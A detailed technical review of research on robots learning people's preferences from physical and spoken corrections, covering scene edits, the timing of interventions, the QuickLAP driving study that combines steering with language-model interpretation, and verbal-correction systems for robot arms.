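In the main test, the robot had to learn to avoid a laptop that stood beside an irrelevant cup. When the researchers moved the arm, all the models learned to avoid the area where the laptop and cup had originally been, rather than the laptop itself. When the researchers moved the laptop instead, the relational model learned something close to the right preference, and it worked when the laptop was in a new place. The graph models learned to avoid too wide an area, and the original method from *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* failed to connect the preference with the laptop.

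In another test, the robot had to learn to avoid the laptop only when it was carrying an open cup. The researchers went back to moving the arm. They gave the robot equal numbers of traces with an open cup and with a closed cup, and marked the closed-cup traces as showing no preference. The original method couldn't tell the cups apart, so it learned the same thing for both. The graph models made almost no errors with the closed cup. The robot could learn this condition only after the researchers gave it a way to register whether a cup was open.

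These results show that, for at least some models, changing the scene can resolve an ambiguity that moving the arm leaves open. They don't show whether people would find this easy, because Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves, knowing what they wanted the robot to learn. They are still planning a user study to find out how people choose between correcting the robot and correcting the scene. All three of their test preferences were about where the robot's hand should go, including a simpler one about avoiding only a laptop. They didn't test a preference about the distance between two objects, although that is their own example of something the arm can't express. The relational model, which did best in the laptop-and-cup test, couldn't represent such a preference because it compares each object only with the robot's hand.

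Editing the scene can also be ambiguous. When the owner moves the laptop away from the robot's path, she may also move it away from the cup. The robot can infer that the laptop matters, but not whether she wanted it further from the robot or from the cup. She could clarify with a second edit that moves only the cup. In a real kitchen, the robot would also have to work out whether she was correcting it or just wanted her laptop somewhere else.

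## What the moment of stepping in reveals

A robot can treat both the owner's decision to step in and her earlier choice to let it carry on as evidence of her preferences. If she watches the cup travel most of the way across the table and grabs the arm only when it turns towards the laptop, she presumably found the earlier part of the path acceptable. The basic update rule starts from the push and does not account for how long she waited.

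### Good enough to leave alone

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) assumes that a supervisor regards some range of behaviour as good enough. She leaves the robot alone while it stays within that range, even if she would have done things differently, and takes over as soon as it leaves. The robot can then use the timing of her takeover to label everything that happened as good enough or not.

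| Part of the episode | What the robot infers |
|---|---|
| Its own driving, until shortly before the takeover | Good enough |
| The last stretch before the takeover | Bad |
| The person's driving | Worth copying |

From these labels the robot learns to score each possible move using a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Good-enough moves must score below a fixed threshold, and bad moves above it. When the person was driving, her move must score lower than the alternatives.

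Spencer and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car learning to make a sharp right turn. They marked the last 15 steps before each takeover, about 3 metres of driving, as bad. When the car learned only from the person's steering, it stopped hitting things after 560 steps, 223 of them with the person driving. When it also learned from the timing of the takeovers, it needed 1,120 steps, 311 of them with the person driving. But the car that learned only from steering weaved along the track, because most of its examples showed someone recovering from a mistake. Its steering scored 0.0217 for jerkiness, compared with 0.0135 when it also learned from timing and 0.0114 for the human driver.

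The researchers had told the driver to step in for jerky steering as well as for likely collisions, so leaving the car alone meant that its steering was smooth enough. In simulation, they also found that a supervisor who steps in too much prevents mistakes that the car could have learned from, while one who steps in too little gives it hardly any information.

Spencer and colleagues also prove that, for cost functions with a suitable mathematical form, a robot can learn to stay within the acceptable range from presses of an emergency stop button alone. A button press doesn't show the robot a better motion, and shouting "stop" at the same instant would give it the same information. So supervising a robot while it acts, whether by hand or by voice, has the advantage of timing over instructing it beforehand.

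### When stepping in is worth the trouble

People don't always step in when they see something they dislike. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, model the decision using what the person would do, what she expects the robot to do, and how much trouble it is to take over:

probability of stepping in = Φ(value of her own action − value she expects from the robot's action − c)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. For example, 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 98% and −1 becomes 16%. The threshold c is higher when stepping in takes more effort.

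Korkmaz and Bıyık give the example of a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. People are more likely to stop the robot if the jar is glass than if it is plastic. Suppose that steering round the jar has a value of 0, breaking a glass jar has a value of −4, and knocking down a plastic one has a value of −1.

| Situation | Value she expects from the robot | c | Chance that she steps in |
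|---|---|---|---|
| Glass jar | −4 | 2 | 98% |
| Plastic jar | −1 | 2 | 16% |
| Glass jar, but she is 90% sure the robot will swerve | −0.4 | 2 | 5% |
| Glass jar, but the controls are hard to reach | −4 | 5 | 16% |

She will probably do nothing in the last three situations. With the plastic jar, this is because she doesn't much mind what happens, but in the two situations with the glass jar, she has other reasons. A robot that took her inaction as approval would be wrong about the glass jar both times.

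The full model also averages over the actions she might take, using the noisily rational formula. The robot doesn't know her values or expectations, so it trains one neural network to predict what she would do and another to predict what she expects from the robot. It fits both networks to the timing of her interventions, and also fits the first to her corrections. The first network then controls the robot.

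This method taught a real robot arm to fit an octagonal block through a hole, reaching 80% success after four rounds of three attempts each. Methods without a model of why people intervene improved little. In a study with ten people, this method's model also predicted interventions better than a neural network trained directly on earlier interventions.

Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model accounts for only the current moment, although people may wait to see whether a robot recovers. The model also assumes that people can predict the robot's behavior accurately. Their participants had watched the robot make three attempts beforehand, so this assumption is more reasonable for them than for someone with a new robot at home.

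### Before and after 876 corrections

Wang and Fitzgerald looked for information in what a robot did before people stepped in, as well as in how they changed its path. The 876 corrections they used come from an experiment at Yale University that Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) first reported in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*. Each person watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could grab the arm at any time. People thought the robot was learning from them and that they would earn more if it succeeded, but it was following paths planned in advance. The 2025 paper describes 60 participants, while later papers using the data describe 120, so the group presumably added people after the first analysis.

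The full dataset has 3,585 corrections. Wang and Fitzgerald used only those made in the first 90% of the robot's path, so that they had enough motion before and after each correction to compare. This left about a quarter of the dataset, which suggests that people usually waited until the shape had almost reached a hole.

They tried two assumptions about how the person judges the robot's behaviour before she intervenes. One was that she sees the behaviour getting steadily worse, so she prefers each moment to the next. The other was that she sees it improve up to a peak and then get worse until she steps in. Either assumption produces preferences between neighbouring moments, and a small neural network learns to score the robot's behaviour to match them. The researchers trained other networks on preferences for the corrected path over the planned one.

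Wang and Fitzgerald tested the scores by using them to infer where the person wanted the shape to go, and by using recent scores to predict how many seconds remained before the person stepped in. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| Preferences used for training | Inferring the goal (KL divergence) | Forecasting the intervention (average error) |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected path over planned path, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 seconds |
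| Corrected path over planned path, as a whole | 0.70 | 1.12 seconds |
| Steady decline before the intervention | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |
| Peak, then decline | 0.24 | 1.11 seconds |

The corrected motion was the best evidence of the goal, and a steady decline was the best predictor of when people would step in. A model that combined these two sources did well on both tests, including with people whose corrections it hadn't been trained on. It was significantly better than an adapted version of MILE on both tests, but not significantly better than the best single source on either.

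The forecasting test was easier than it sounds. Every path in it led to an intervention, so the model had to predict only when people would step in, not whether they would. The researchers also gave it the right goal. The network had learned to lower its score until someone stepped in, so the score partly just tracked the time left before the intervention. The steady-decline model's more impressive result was inferring the goal fairly well without using the corrected motion, although the robot was often already heading for a spot near the right hole, so its path gave a clue.

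Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested more directly whether timing gives information about the goal that the motion doesn't. They inferred the goal from where people first grabbed the gripper and which way they began to move it. Adding the timing improved these early guesses, except when they included the very latest corrections. Timing added nothing once the model included the point where people let go of the gripper, which was usually very close to the goal.

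In this task, timing helped a robot work out sooner what the finished correction would have shown anyway, which could be useful for shared autonomy. But the goal was easy to put into words, since anyone could have said "the red hole". Wang and Fitzgerald also didn't use the learned values to control a robot.

### Stricter with a better robot

The 2025 study tested whether people correct a robot differently depending on how good it is. Half of the 60 participants supervised a robot that would have succeeded in 75% of its attempts without help, and the other half supervised one that would have succeeded in 25%. Wang and colleagues also varied how easy it was to tell the robot's target from its motion. Some participants saw short, direct paths, some saw exaggerated paths that showed early on which hole the robot was heading for, and some saw misleading paths that started towards the wrong holes.

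People corrected the good robot sooner than the poor one, although the researchers had expected them to trust it more and correct it later. With direct paths, the good robot had 14.2% of its path left when people stepped in, compared with 4.6% for the poor one. With exaggerated paths, the figures were 16.1% and 4.4%. The readability of the motion did not significantly affect how accurately people judged whether a correction was necessary.

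Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect a lot from a good robot and react to the first sign of a mistake, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail. If so, the standard people apply depends on the robot's record as well as the task. An owner might stop a reliable robot 30 cm from her laptop and a clumsy one at 10 cm, although she wants both to keep the same distance. As it improved, a robot that treated her threshold as fixed could wrongly infer that her preferences had changed.

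The paper also reports that people missed 11.3% of the necessary corrections with the poor robot and only 2.8% with the good one, but this doesn't fit its totals. The poor robot made 1,920 attempts, of which 1,440 would have failed. If people had missed 11.3% of those failures, they would have made about 1,290 corrections, including the unnecessary ones, but the paper reports 1,411.

The totals fit much better if 11.3% and 2.8% are the proportions of *uncorrected* attempts that failed. The paper gives those proportions as 4.1% for the poor robot and 7.1% for the good one, so the two measures may have been switched. People would then have missed a larger share of the good robot's failures (7.1%, compared with 4.1% for the poor robot), as the researchers originally predicted. The finding that people made more unnecessary corrections to the good robot, 9.8% compared with 2.0%, seems to have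 the same problem. The timing results are unaffected.

This changes what a robot should infer when nobody corrects it. Wang and colleagues advise treating the lack of a correction as weaker approval when the robot is good. But about one in nine of the poor robot's uncorrected attempts failed, compared with one in 36 of the good robot's. The poor robot failed much more often, so even an attentive supervisor left more failures uncorrected. To judge how much approval a lack of correction implies, a robot needs an estimate of how often it is wrong.

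### Impatience, distrust and inattention

People may also step in for reasons that have little to do with how they want the task done. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks. The robot's individual moves were about as good when people took over as when they didn't, but people tended to take over after the robot had stalled or lost progress for a while. This pattern conflicts with MILE and with Spencer and colleagues' model, which are both based on single moments, but it fits the declining values in Wang and Fitzgerald's study.

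Someone who takes over from a stalled robot may think it has gone wrong, or may just be tired of waiting. Suppose the owner grabs the arm because it is creeping past her laptop and she wants it to hurry up. If the robot marks the last few seconds as bad, it may learn to be less careful around laptops. In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, people's corrections were also often worse than their full demonstrations. The robot therefore treats a correction as something to try, which it can drop if another way works better.

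Distrust can be just as misleading. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes a person clearing a table with a robot who stopped it from moving a wine glass because they had little trust in it. The robot could wrongly infer that the glass should stay on the table. MILE allows for low expectations of the robot, but it can't distinguish them from a strong preference using one intervention. In its formula, a 50% chance of a loss of 8 has the same effect as a certain loss of 4, so the person may think the robot is clumsy or value the glass highly. People who trust a robot too much create the opposite problem by failing to step in even when it is about to make a serious mistake.

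Inattentive people step in too late. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a vehicle that drifts off its path before the supervisor takes over, just before it hits a tree. The vehicle learns to avoid trees but may not learn to stay on the path. When Zhu and colleagues collected their own data, supervisors sometimes reacted too late to prevent a crash, or waited to see whether the vehicle would recover.

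Their method treats a longer stretch before each intervention as possibly bad, then compares it with stretches where nobody stepped in. A lack of intervention is weaker evidence if the supervisor was distracted, so they also ask supervisors roughly how much error they had let build up. They argue that people generally know afterwards roughly how late they were. In simulations, the method reduced crashes compared with methods that ignored the delay. The vehicle could make better use of the timing of interventions because supervisors also reported how closely they had been watching.

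## Correcting a car by steering wheel and by voice

Zhu and colleagues asked supervisors afterwards how late they had been, but people can also say what is wrong while they correct it. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared how well a simulated car learned when people corrected it by steering, by speaking, or by doing both at once. This compares motion with words more directly than the experiments on pushing a robot arm did, but the car had information about the steering even in the "language only" condition.

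In the main example, a semi-autonomous car is approaching some traffic cones and the driver swerves away. She may want to keep clear of the cones, but she might instead prefer the other lane, or even want to be near a puddle on that side of the road. If she shouts "Stay away!" without touching the wheel, the car can't tell what to stay away from or how far to go. If she does both, the car can work out more, because she has asked it to stay away from something and has steered away from the cones.

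The basic update rule would change the weights on cones, lane position and puddles at once. Losey and colleagues' rule, which changes one weight at a time, could pick the wrong weight, because a swerve can easily change lane position more than distance from a cone. The driver's words give the car a better way to choose which weight to change.

### Turning a sentence into numbers

The car scores its driving on up to six features: its speed, how well centred it is in its lane, whether it is on the road, and its distance from cones, other cars and puddles. Learning from what the driver says requires identifying which features the driver means and how their weights should change. Abi Nader and colleagues do this with two requests to a language model, GPT-4o.

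In one request, the model labels each feature 0 or 1 for relevance to what the driver said. The prompt includes a warning that a feature may be irrelevant even if the correction changed it a lot. In the other request, the model estimates how far each weight should go up or down and rates its confidence from 0 to 1. For example, "Stay away from cones" should produce a large shift and high confidence for cones, while "Stay away!" should produce a smaller shift and lower confidence, perhaps for both cones and puddles.

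Along with the driver's words, both prompts list how much her steering changed each feature. The request for shifts also includes the weights the car would have after learning from the steering alone. The language model therefore interprets "Stay away!" using the information that she has just steered away from a cone.

The researchers also cap the shift for each feature at five times the change that the steering made to it. If the swerve raised the score for distance from cones by 0.4, the language model can shift it by at most 2. If the driver says "slow down" but her correction leaves the speed score unchanged, the cap reduces the proposed shift to zero. This keeps the learning stable, but it removes one of the main advantages of speech, the freedom to choose the topic, because the driver can only explain her correction.

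### Mixing the words with the swerve

The car treats the language model's proposed shift as an imprecise measurement of the change the driver wants. It then looks for the change in weight, x, that maximises:

feature change × x − precision × x² ÷ 2 − (language shift − x)² ÷ (2 × variance)

The first two terms are the same as in learning from a push, with the precision setting how strongly the car holds on to its old weight. The last term penalises it for disagreeing with the language model. The variance says how imprecise the model's proposal is, so a low variance makes disagreement costly. The expression peaks at:

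change in weight = (variance × feature change + language shift) ÷ (precision × variance + 1)

Suppose the precision is 1, the swerve raised the score for distance from cones by 0.4, and the language model proposes a shift of 1. If the model is confident, with a variance of 0.1, the weight rises by (0.04 + 1) ÷ 1.1, or about 0.95. If the driver was vague and the variance is 9, the weight rises by (3.6 + 1) ÷ 10, or 0.46. The swerve alone would have raised it by 0.4, so the vague sentence adds only 0.06.

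In effect, the car takes a weighted average of two values, 0.4 from the steering and 1 from the language model. The language model's value gets 91% of the weight when the model is confident and 10% when the driver is vague.

The precision depends on whether the language model marks the feature as relevant. In the researchers' experiments, it was about 1 for relevant features and about a million for the others, so the others' weights hardly change. The table shows what the car might learn from one swerve. The figures for "Stay away!" assume that the language model marks both cones and puddles as relevant and gives a shift of 1 for cones and 0.5 for puddles, each with a variance of 9.

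| Feature | Change caused by the swerve | Weight change, steering only | With "Stay away from the cones!" | With "Stay away!" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from cones | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.95 | +0.46 |
| Distance from puddles | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.13 |
| Staying centred in the lane | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The car learns from the steering alone to give less weight to puddles and lane position, which the driver never intended. The specific sentence prevents both mistakes. "Stay away!" prevents the lane mistake but only reduces the puddle mistake.

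The weight given to the words depends heavily on the language model's estimate of its own confidence. With the researchers' settings, a confidence of 0.79 gives a variance of 0.1, while 0.29 gives a variance of 9. At 0.5, the words count for about 41% of the average. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that the confidence estimates are reasonably accurate, and suggest testing what happens when the estimates are wrong.

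The formula also treats the sentence and the swerve as separate evidence, although the language model's input includes the swerve's effect when it proposes a shift. If it proposes a large shift for cones because the car moved away from them, the same movement counts twice. This may do little harm when the steering is good, but it would reinforce an accidental movement if the language model treated that movement as intentional.

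### Simulated drivers

Abi Nader and colleagues first tested the method on simulated drivers whose preferences they had specified as weights. In four road scenes, the driver corrected the car when it came too close to a cone and said one of six phrases, from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone". The program generated the corrections by planning with the driver's true weights, so they were as good as possible.

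The researchers scaled the learned and correct weights to the same overall size before comparing them, so the error depends only on the relative importance of the features. An error of zero means a perfect match. The table shows the average error after four corrections. The "filtered" method uses the language model only to decide which features are relevant, then learns from the steering.

| Scene | Steering only | Steering, filtered by words | Full method | Reduction from steering only to full method |
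|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, one cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 70% |
| Two lanes, a cone and a puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 87% |
| Three lanes, with another car | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 23% |
| Four lanes, with several cars | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 35% |

The paper's abstract reports an error reduction of over 70%, but the full method achieved this only in the two simplest scenes. Across all four scenes, the average error fell by 59%, from 0.51 to 0.21. The paper reports the best result as 0.076 plus or minus 0.109 and describes the margin as the standard error across six sentences. The standard error of six numbers that can't be negative is never larger than their average, so the 0.109 must be a misprint or some other measure of spread.

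The gains may have been smaller in the busier scenes because none of the six sentences mentioned a car. In those scenes, the simulated driver gave other cars the most weight, 50 compared with 40 for cones. Even if a language model interpreted "Steer clear of the cone" perfectly, the sentence would provide no information about cars.

Even vague sentences helped. Averaged over the four scenes, the error was 0.51 for steering alone, 0.28 with "Be careful", and 0.17 with "Steer clear of the cone". "Be careful" doesn't mention an object or a direction, so the language model must have relied on the list of feature changes and its general knowledge of driving.

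The language model must also have supplied the size of the weight changes, because no sentence in the test said how much cones matter compared with lane position. The right weights for these were 40 and 2.5 in most scenes. Deciding which features were relevant reduced the average error from 0.51 to 0.37, and adding the language model's proposed shifts reduced it to 0.21. A plausible size for the change is useful in a car, even though the driver didn't specify it.

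Some of the improvement may also have come from taking bigger steps. The language model could propose a shift five times as large as the car would make from steering alone, and the right weight on cones was far higher than the weights on most other features. None of the comparison methods took larger steps from motion alone, so the results don't show how much of the gain came from step size.

In a separate simulation, a robot arm carried a block past an obstacle, and the remarks included "Go left" and "AHH!". The error was 0.102 with physical corrections alone, 0.100 with filtering and 0.044 with the full method. Knowing which features were relevant hardly helped, unlike in the driving scenes. Nearly all the improvement came from the proposed shifts.

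### Taking the steering out of the prompt

The language-only condition did about as well as the full method. The errors were 0.202 for language only and 0.206 for the full method in the four-lane scene, and 0.043 and 0.044 for the robot arm. In the language-only condition, the language model still received the list of feature changes, and the researchers left out only the part of the formula that adds the physical correction directly. The similar errors therefore don't show that steering adds nothing once a person has spoken.

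The condition therefore tests whether a language model given information about a correction can choose the new weights by itself. When the simulated driver swerves and says "Be careful", the model's input might show that the distance from cones increased and the lane position got worse, so the model can guess that she is worried about the cone. A passenger who said "Be careful" without touching the wheel would give the car much less information.

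In an appendix, Abi Nader and colleagues report a stricter test in which they gave the language model the sentence without the feature changes or the car's current weights. The error was much higher than with the full method for both the car and the robot arm, and the model couldn't identify what vague remarks such as "Careful!" referred to. So the language model had needed the steering to interpret the words, even when the formula didn't use it.

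This test is also confounded because it removed both the current weights and the feature changes. Without the weights, the language model has no information about how much importance the car already gives to cones, so it can't easily choose a suitable shift even for a clear instruction. A version that kept the weights and removed only the feature changes would show how much the motion contributed. The test could also have included a description of the scene from the driver's point of view ("there is a cone directly ahead"), since a person who hears "Careful!" can usually look out of the window.

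Abi Nader and colleagues argue that removing physical corrections would change the task, because people in their setting speak to explain a correction they are making. That is a fair reason for this design, but it means the experiment measures how well people can explain a correction, not how well they could teach the car by talking to it from the back seat. The researchers leave that second question for future work. Other researchers have built robots that people correct by speech alone.

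### Twelve experts and fifteen drivers

Real people steer less accurately than simulated ones and choose their own words. Abi Nader and colleagues began with a pilot study of 12 expert users, who watched the right path, then corrected a simulated robot arm with a hand controller while talking into a microphone. They did this three times, and the robot used a different learning method each time. Both methods that used language did better than physical corrections alone. As in the simulations, the language-only and full methods had similar errors.

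In the pilot, recording the speech took about a second, transcribing it took one or two, and the two requests to the language model took 0.4 to 1.5 seconds each, for a total of about three to six seconds. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels roughly 40 to 80 metres in that time. The driver can still steer away from the cones immediately, but what she says affects only the car's later driving. Abi Nader and colleagues expect faster models and transcription to bring the delay below a second.

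The main study had 15 participants, aged 22 to 35, who used a gaming steering wheel and pedals. The researchers call them non-experts, although many had technical backgrounds. Each person taught the car three times, using steering only, language only and both, on three different roads. As in the studies of robot arms, the researchers chose the preference and showed people the correct way to drive beforehand. Afterwards, people watched what the car had learned, rated it on a seven-point scale and ranked the three methods.

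| | Steering only | Language only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the learned weights (lower is better) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Understood what the person wanted | 2.03 | 3.40 | 3.83 |
| Was easy to use | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.53 |
| Was predictable | 2.30 | 2.37 | 2.80 |
| Worked with the person | 2.40 | 3.23 | 3.50 |
| Average rank (3 is best) | 1.67 | 1.80 | 2.53 |

Using both steering and language reduced the error by about a fifth compared with either method alone. According to the researchers' tests, a difference this large would arise by chance 4% of the time against steering alone and 1.5% against language alone. The evidence is reasonable for a study of 15 people, but the gain is far below the advertised 70%. The smaller gain seems to come from the use of real steering and speech rather than from the choice of scenes, because the simulated drivers' error fell by 54% on average in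 the same three scenes.

People also preferred the combined method overall. They rated it significantly higher than steering alone for understanding them and for working with them, but not for ease of use or predictability. The result for working with people is uncertain because an earlier version of the paper gave a p-value of 0.048 for the overall differences in that rating, but the reported test statistic corresponds to about 0.08.

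The ratings suggest that people felt better understood when they could speak, whether or not the car learned more. The language-only condition scored 3.40 for understanding and the steering-only condition scored 2.03, although the errors were almost identical. The researchers don't report whether this difference was statistically reliable. If the difference is real, a designer who judged a robot by how well understood people felt could overestimate what it had learned from their words.

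The low score for steering also shows why ratings from different studies should be compared with caution. Bajcsy and colleagues' robot scored 5.10 on similar questions after learning from pushes alone, but it had an easier task and people compared it with a robot that couldn't learn. In this study, the car had several weights to learn, and people compared steering with methods that let them explain themselves.

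### Why language did worse with real drivers

The language-only version did nearly as well as the full method in the simulations and the pilot, but not in the main study. Abi Nader and colleagues attribute this to how people talked. The simulated drivers said things like "Avoid the obstacle", which fits the car's feature for distance from cones. Real drivers often said what they wanted the car to do, such as "move to the right lane".

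Any driver would understand that instruction, and it may have accurately described the driving the person had just seen. But the car had no feature for which lane it was in, only for how well centred it was. It needed the reason the right lane was better, which neither the sentence nor the steering included. Steering to the right did change the distance from the cones, though, and the car could measure that. Steering had an advantage partly because the car could convert it into features automatically, whereas it had to infer how the words related to them. With different features, the same sentence might have been the better evidence.

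The design of the study may also have put language at a disadvantage. To keep the three conditions similar, the researchers had people start every kind of feedback by moving the steering wheel, which began a five-second recording. Someone in the language-only condition might have given the wheel a quick tug just to start recording. The language model would then have received feature changes that had little to do with what she wanted, and the cap would have tied its proposals to the size of those changes. In the pilot, where the language-only condition did well, the experts had been told to steer and speak at the same time. This explanation is speculative, but the researchers could test it by comparing how well people steered in each condition.

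### When the words and the steering disagree

One participant told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while accidentally steering towards it. If the car had learned from the steering alone, it would have given less weight to keeping its distance. Abi Nader and colleagues report that their formula balanced the two signals and prevented this.

Whether it does so in general depends on the language model's confidence. Suppose the steering lowers the score for distance from cones by 0.4 and the language model proposes a shift of +1. With a variance of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.87, as the driver wants. With a variance of 9, it falls by 0.26, and the car learns to drive closer to cones even though she just told it to stay away. With the researchers' settings, the two signals cancel at a confidence of about 0.43.

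The formula averages a swerve and a sentence in the same way whether they agree or conflict, although a conflict is a sign that something has gone wrong. The driver may have turned the wheel the wrong way, the transcription may be wrong, or she may be talking about a different obstacle. Bobu and colleagues' method for robot arms learns less from a push that its features can't explain, and a car could similarly learn less, or ask a question, when the words and the steering conflict. The language model might detect the conflict because it receives the feature changes, but it can respond only by changing its answers about relevance, shift and confidence. Abi Nader and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't measured how well their method handles contradictions.

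Another participant made the simpler mistake of pronouncing "cone" as "coin", and the language model interpreted the word correctly because the scene contained a cone and no coins. The list of features alone would have been enough to correct this, so the example doesn't show that the steering helped.

### Vague instructions with a full demonstration

The same research group has also combined language with demonstrations. *Masked IRL* describes a robot arm that delivers a mug on a table, with a laptop and a person nearby. A neural network learns to score each moment from 19 numbers, including the position and rotation of the robot's hand and the positions of the laptop and the person. The robot isn't given features such as distance from the laptop.

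With so many numbers and few demonstrations, the network easily picks up coincidences. If the person happened to stand on the left in most of the demonstrations, it may learn that their position matters. The researchers ask a language model which of the 19 numbers are relevant to an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop". During training, they randomly change the irrelevant numbers and penalise the network if its score changes, so it gradually learns to ignore them.

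In simulation, a network trained only on demonstrations and instructions needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to perform as well. Deleting the irrelevant numbers altogether worked well when the language model's list was perfect but badly when it contained mistakes. With a penalty, the demonstrations can outweigh a mistake. *QuickLAP* is closer to deletion, because a feature that the language model wrongly marks as irrelevant can hardly change, however clearly the driver steers. A more moderate precision for features marked as irrelevant might let the driver's steering correct such mistakes.

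The method also worked with a real robot. Two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations covering 50 preferences. The robot used the learned scores to choose among recorded paths. The gap between its choices and the best available path was 44.8% smaller than with the network trained without the relevance lists. With perfect lists instead of the language model's, the gap was 59.4% smaller.

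Another test in *Masked IRL* is closer to the case of the driver who shouts "Stay away!" The researchers removed a word or phrase from each instruction, leaving either a relation without an object ("Stay close") or an object without a relation ("Table"). They gave a language model the incomplete instruction, a demonstration and the shortest path between the demonstration's start and end. If the demonstrated path bends around the laptop and the shortest path doesn't, "Stay away" probably means "Stay away from the laptop".

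The language model recovered the right instruction 76.4% of the time. There were three possible objects and two possible relations, so guessing would have been right about 42% of the time. When the model worked from the incomplete instructions, 53% of the numbers it marked as relevant really were. Restoring the missing words raised this to 71%. On preferences it hadn't been trained on, the full method picked the better of two paths 21.4% more often than a network trained on the incomplete instructions without masking. This result slightly overstates the method's performance, because the researchers ran the step that restores the missing words five times and trained on the most accurate set.

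Complete instructions worked better still, as 79% of the marked numbers were relevant and no relevant ones were missing. In this test, a person could help the robot more by adding the word "laptop" than by giving a demonstration from which it could guess the word.

The researchers built every preference in the simulations from five features, such as distance from the laptop and the angle of the mug. A simulated person could want more of a feature, want less of it or not care, but couldn't want one feature twice as much as another. A complete sentence could therefore state any of these preferences, and in the test with incomplete instructions, the demonstrations only had to make up for words the researchers had taken out.

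## Correcting a robot by saying what went wrong

The drivers in the car study spoke to explain a swerve, but someone who only talks to a robot has to put everything the robot needs into words. The robot then needs a way to turn those words into movement. By 2024, researchers had tried several methods for doing this, most of which still required a person to use their hands.

In *No, to the Right*, Cui, Shivakumar and colleagues (2023) let people talk to a robot arm while steering it with a joystick. The stick had only two axes, so the robot's software used the person's words to set what each axis did. Someone putting a book on a shelf could move it there with the stick, see that it was at the wrong angle and say "tilt down a little bit". The stick would then tilt the robot's hand, and the person would use it to control how far the hand tilted.

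Twelve students succeeded more often at grasping, moving and placing objects with this system than with one that accepted only a single instruction at the start, or with a robot that worked alone. But the robot learned nothing for next time. It also interpreted each remark separately, so it couldn't make sense of "no, the other way". Some students did most of the task through small corrections, one axis at a time.

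In *Yell At Your Robot*, Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024) built a robot that learned from what people said. One neural network chose the next instruction in words, and a second network carried it out. People could overrule the first network with remarks such as "move a bit to the left" or "use the sponge to open the bag wider". The robot followed these corrections at once, and the researchers later retrained the first network on them. In tests on packing a bag, making trail mix and cleaning a plate, success at the stages of each task rose by 15 to 50 percentage points while people were correcting the robot, and by 15 to 45 points when the retrained robot worked alone.

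The second network didn't change during this process. Operators had already demonstrated the movements that went with the corrections by steering the robot and describing aloud what they were doing. So a spoken correction could only produce a movement that someone had shown the robot earlier.

### Words alone and words with a takeover

*Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to testing words without motion. In its system, OLAF, a person watched the robot, pressed a button to stop it and typed what it should have done, such as "To pickup the tomato sauce, you should move to your left." The language model GPT-4 received the positions of the robot and the object and picked the simple movement that best fitted the comment. The researchers then added that movement to the robot's actions from just before the stop and retrained the robot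 on the result.

They ran this on four simulated tasks, such as operating a coffee machine and threading, with and without letting a person take over the controls. The table shows their results averaged across the tasks.

| What the robot learned from | Success |
|---|---|
| Its own attempts, unchanged | 46.0% |
| GPT-4's choice of movement, with no comment from the person | 55.4% |
| Short comments, such as "Move closer to the cup" | 57.4% |
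| Detailed comments that gave a direction | 63.8% |
| Takeovers without comments | 81.3% |
| Takeovers and comments | 86.0% |

Detailed comments alone raised success by 17.8 percentage points, but more than half of that gain appeared without any comment. GPT-4 had information about the task and the location of everything, so it could often guess what the robot should have done. Adding a short comment raised success by only two more points. The robot was also learning from when the person chose to stop it.

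Takeovers helped much more than comments, but this isn't a fair comparison of physical and verbal correction. A PhD student with robotics experience did the takeovers, which showed the robot how to continue the task. An undergraduate with no robotics experience wrote the comments, which covered only the last moments before the stop.

On a real robot arm, adding comments to takeovers raised success from 35.3% to 73.5% on one task and from 52.9% to 70.6% on another. Liu and colleagues think this is because a takeover begins after the mistake, so it teaches the robot to recover. For example, a robot that had dropped an object could learn from a takeover to pick it up again but would still copy its own decision to let go, which the comment replaced.

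### Keeping a correction as a written rule

A robot can also store a correction as text. In *A Few Words Go a Long Way* (Chen, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a program to control a robot arm, using ready-made tools for finding objects, grasping them and planning movements. If the robot fails, a person can correct it without a demonstration by saying, for example, "The grasp was too high, try picking it up from the rim." The model rewrites the program and saves the lesson as a short rule or piece of code, which it reads before writing the next program.

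The robot succeeded in 81% of trials across eight tasks, including closing a drawer and folding a cloth, after an expert gave it up to five spoken or typed corrections per task. When a vision-language model wrote the corrections instead, the robot succeeded in 38%. The expert evidently noticed things that the model missed.

Chen and colleagues also had six people teach the robot to place a cup upright on a table and then a box upright on a shelf. When the robot kept the rules from the first task, people had to correct it 0.83 times per trial on the second, compared with 4.67 times when it started without them. Three of the six didn't have to correct it at all. The study was very small and had no physical corrections for comparison. But no one touched the arm, so this is good evidence that people can teach a robot something reusable just by talking to it.

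Language can also convey a rough amount. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (*What Can One Sentence Fix?*, 2026) turned remarks such as "move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" into a brief nudge added to the robot's own movements. The person could choose from only three sizes, "slightly", "more" and "much". After the researchers moved the base of a real arm, the arm began missing most of its grasps. One sentence for each failing set of ten trials raised its successes from 10 to 30 out of 30 in two tests with familiar objects, and from 2 to 24 with a new object.

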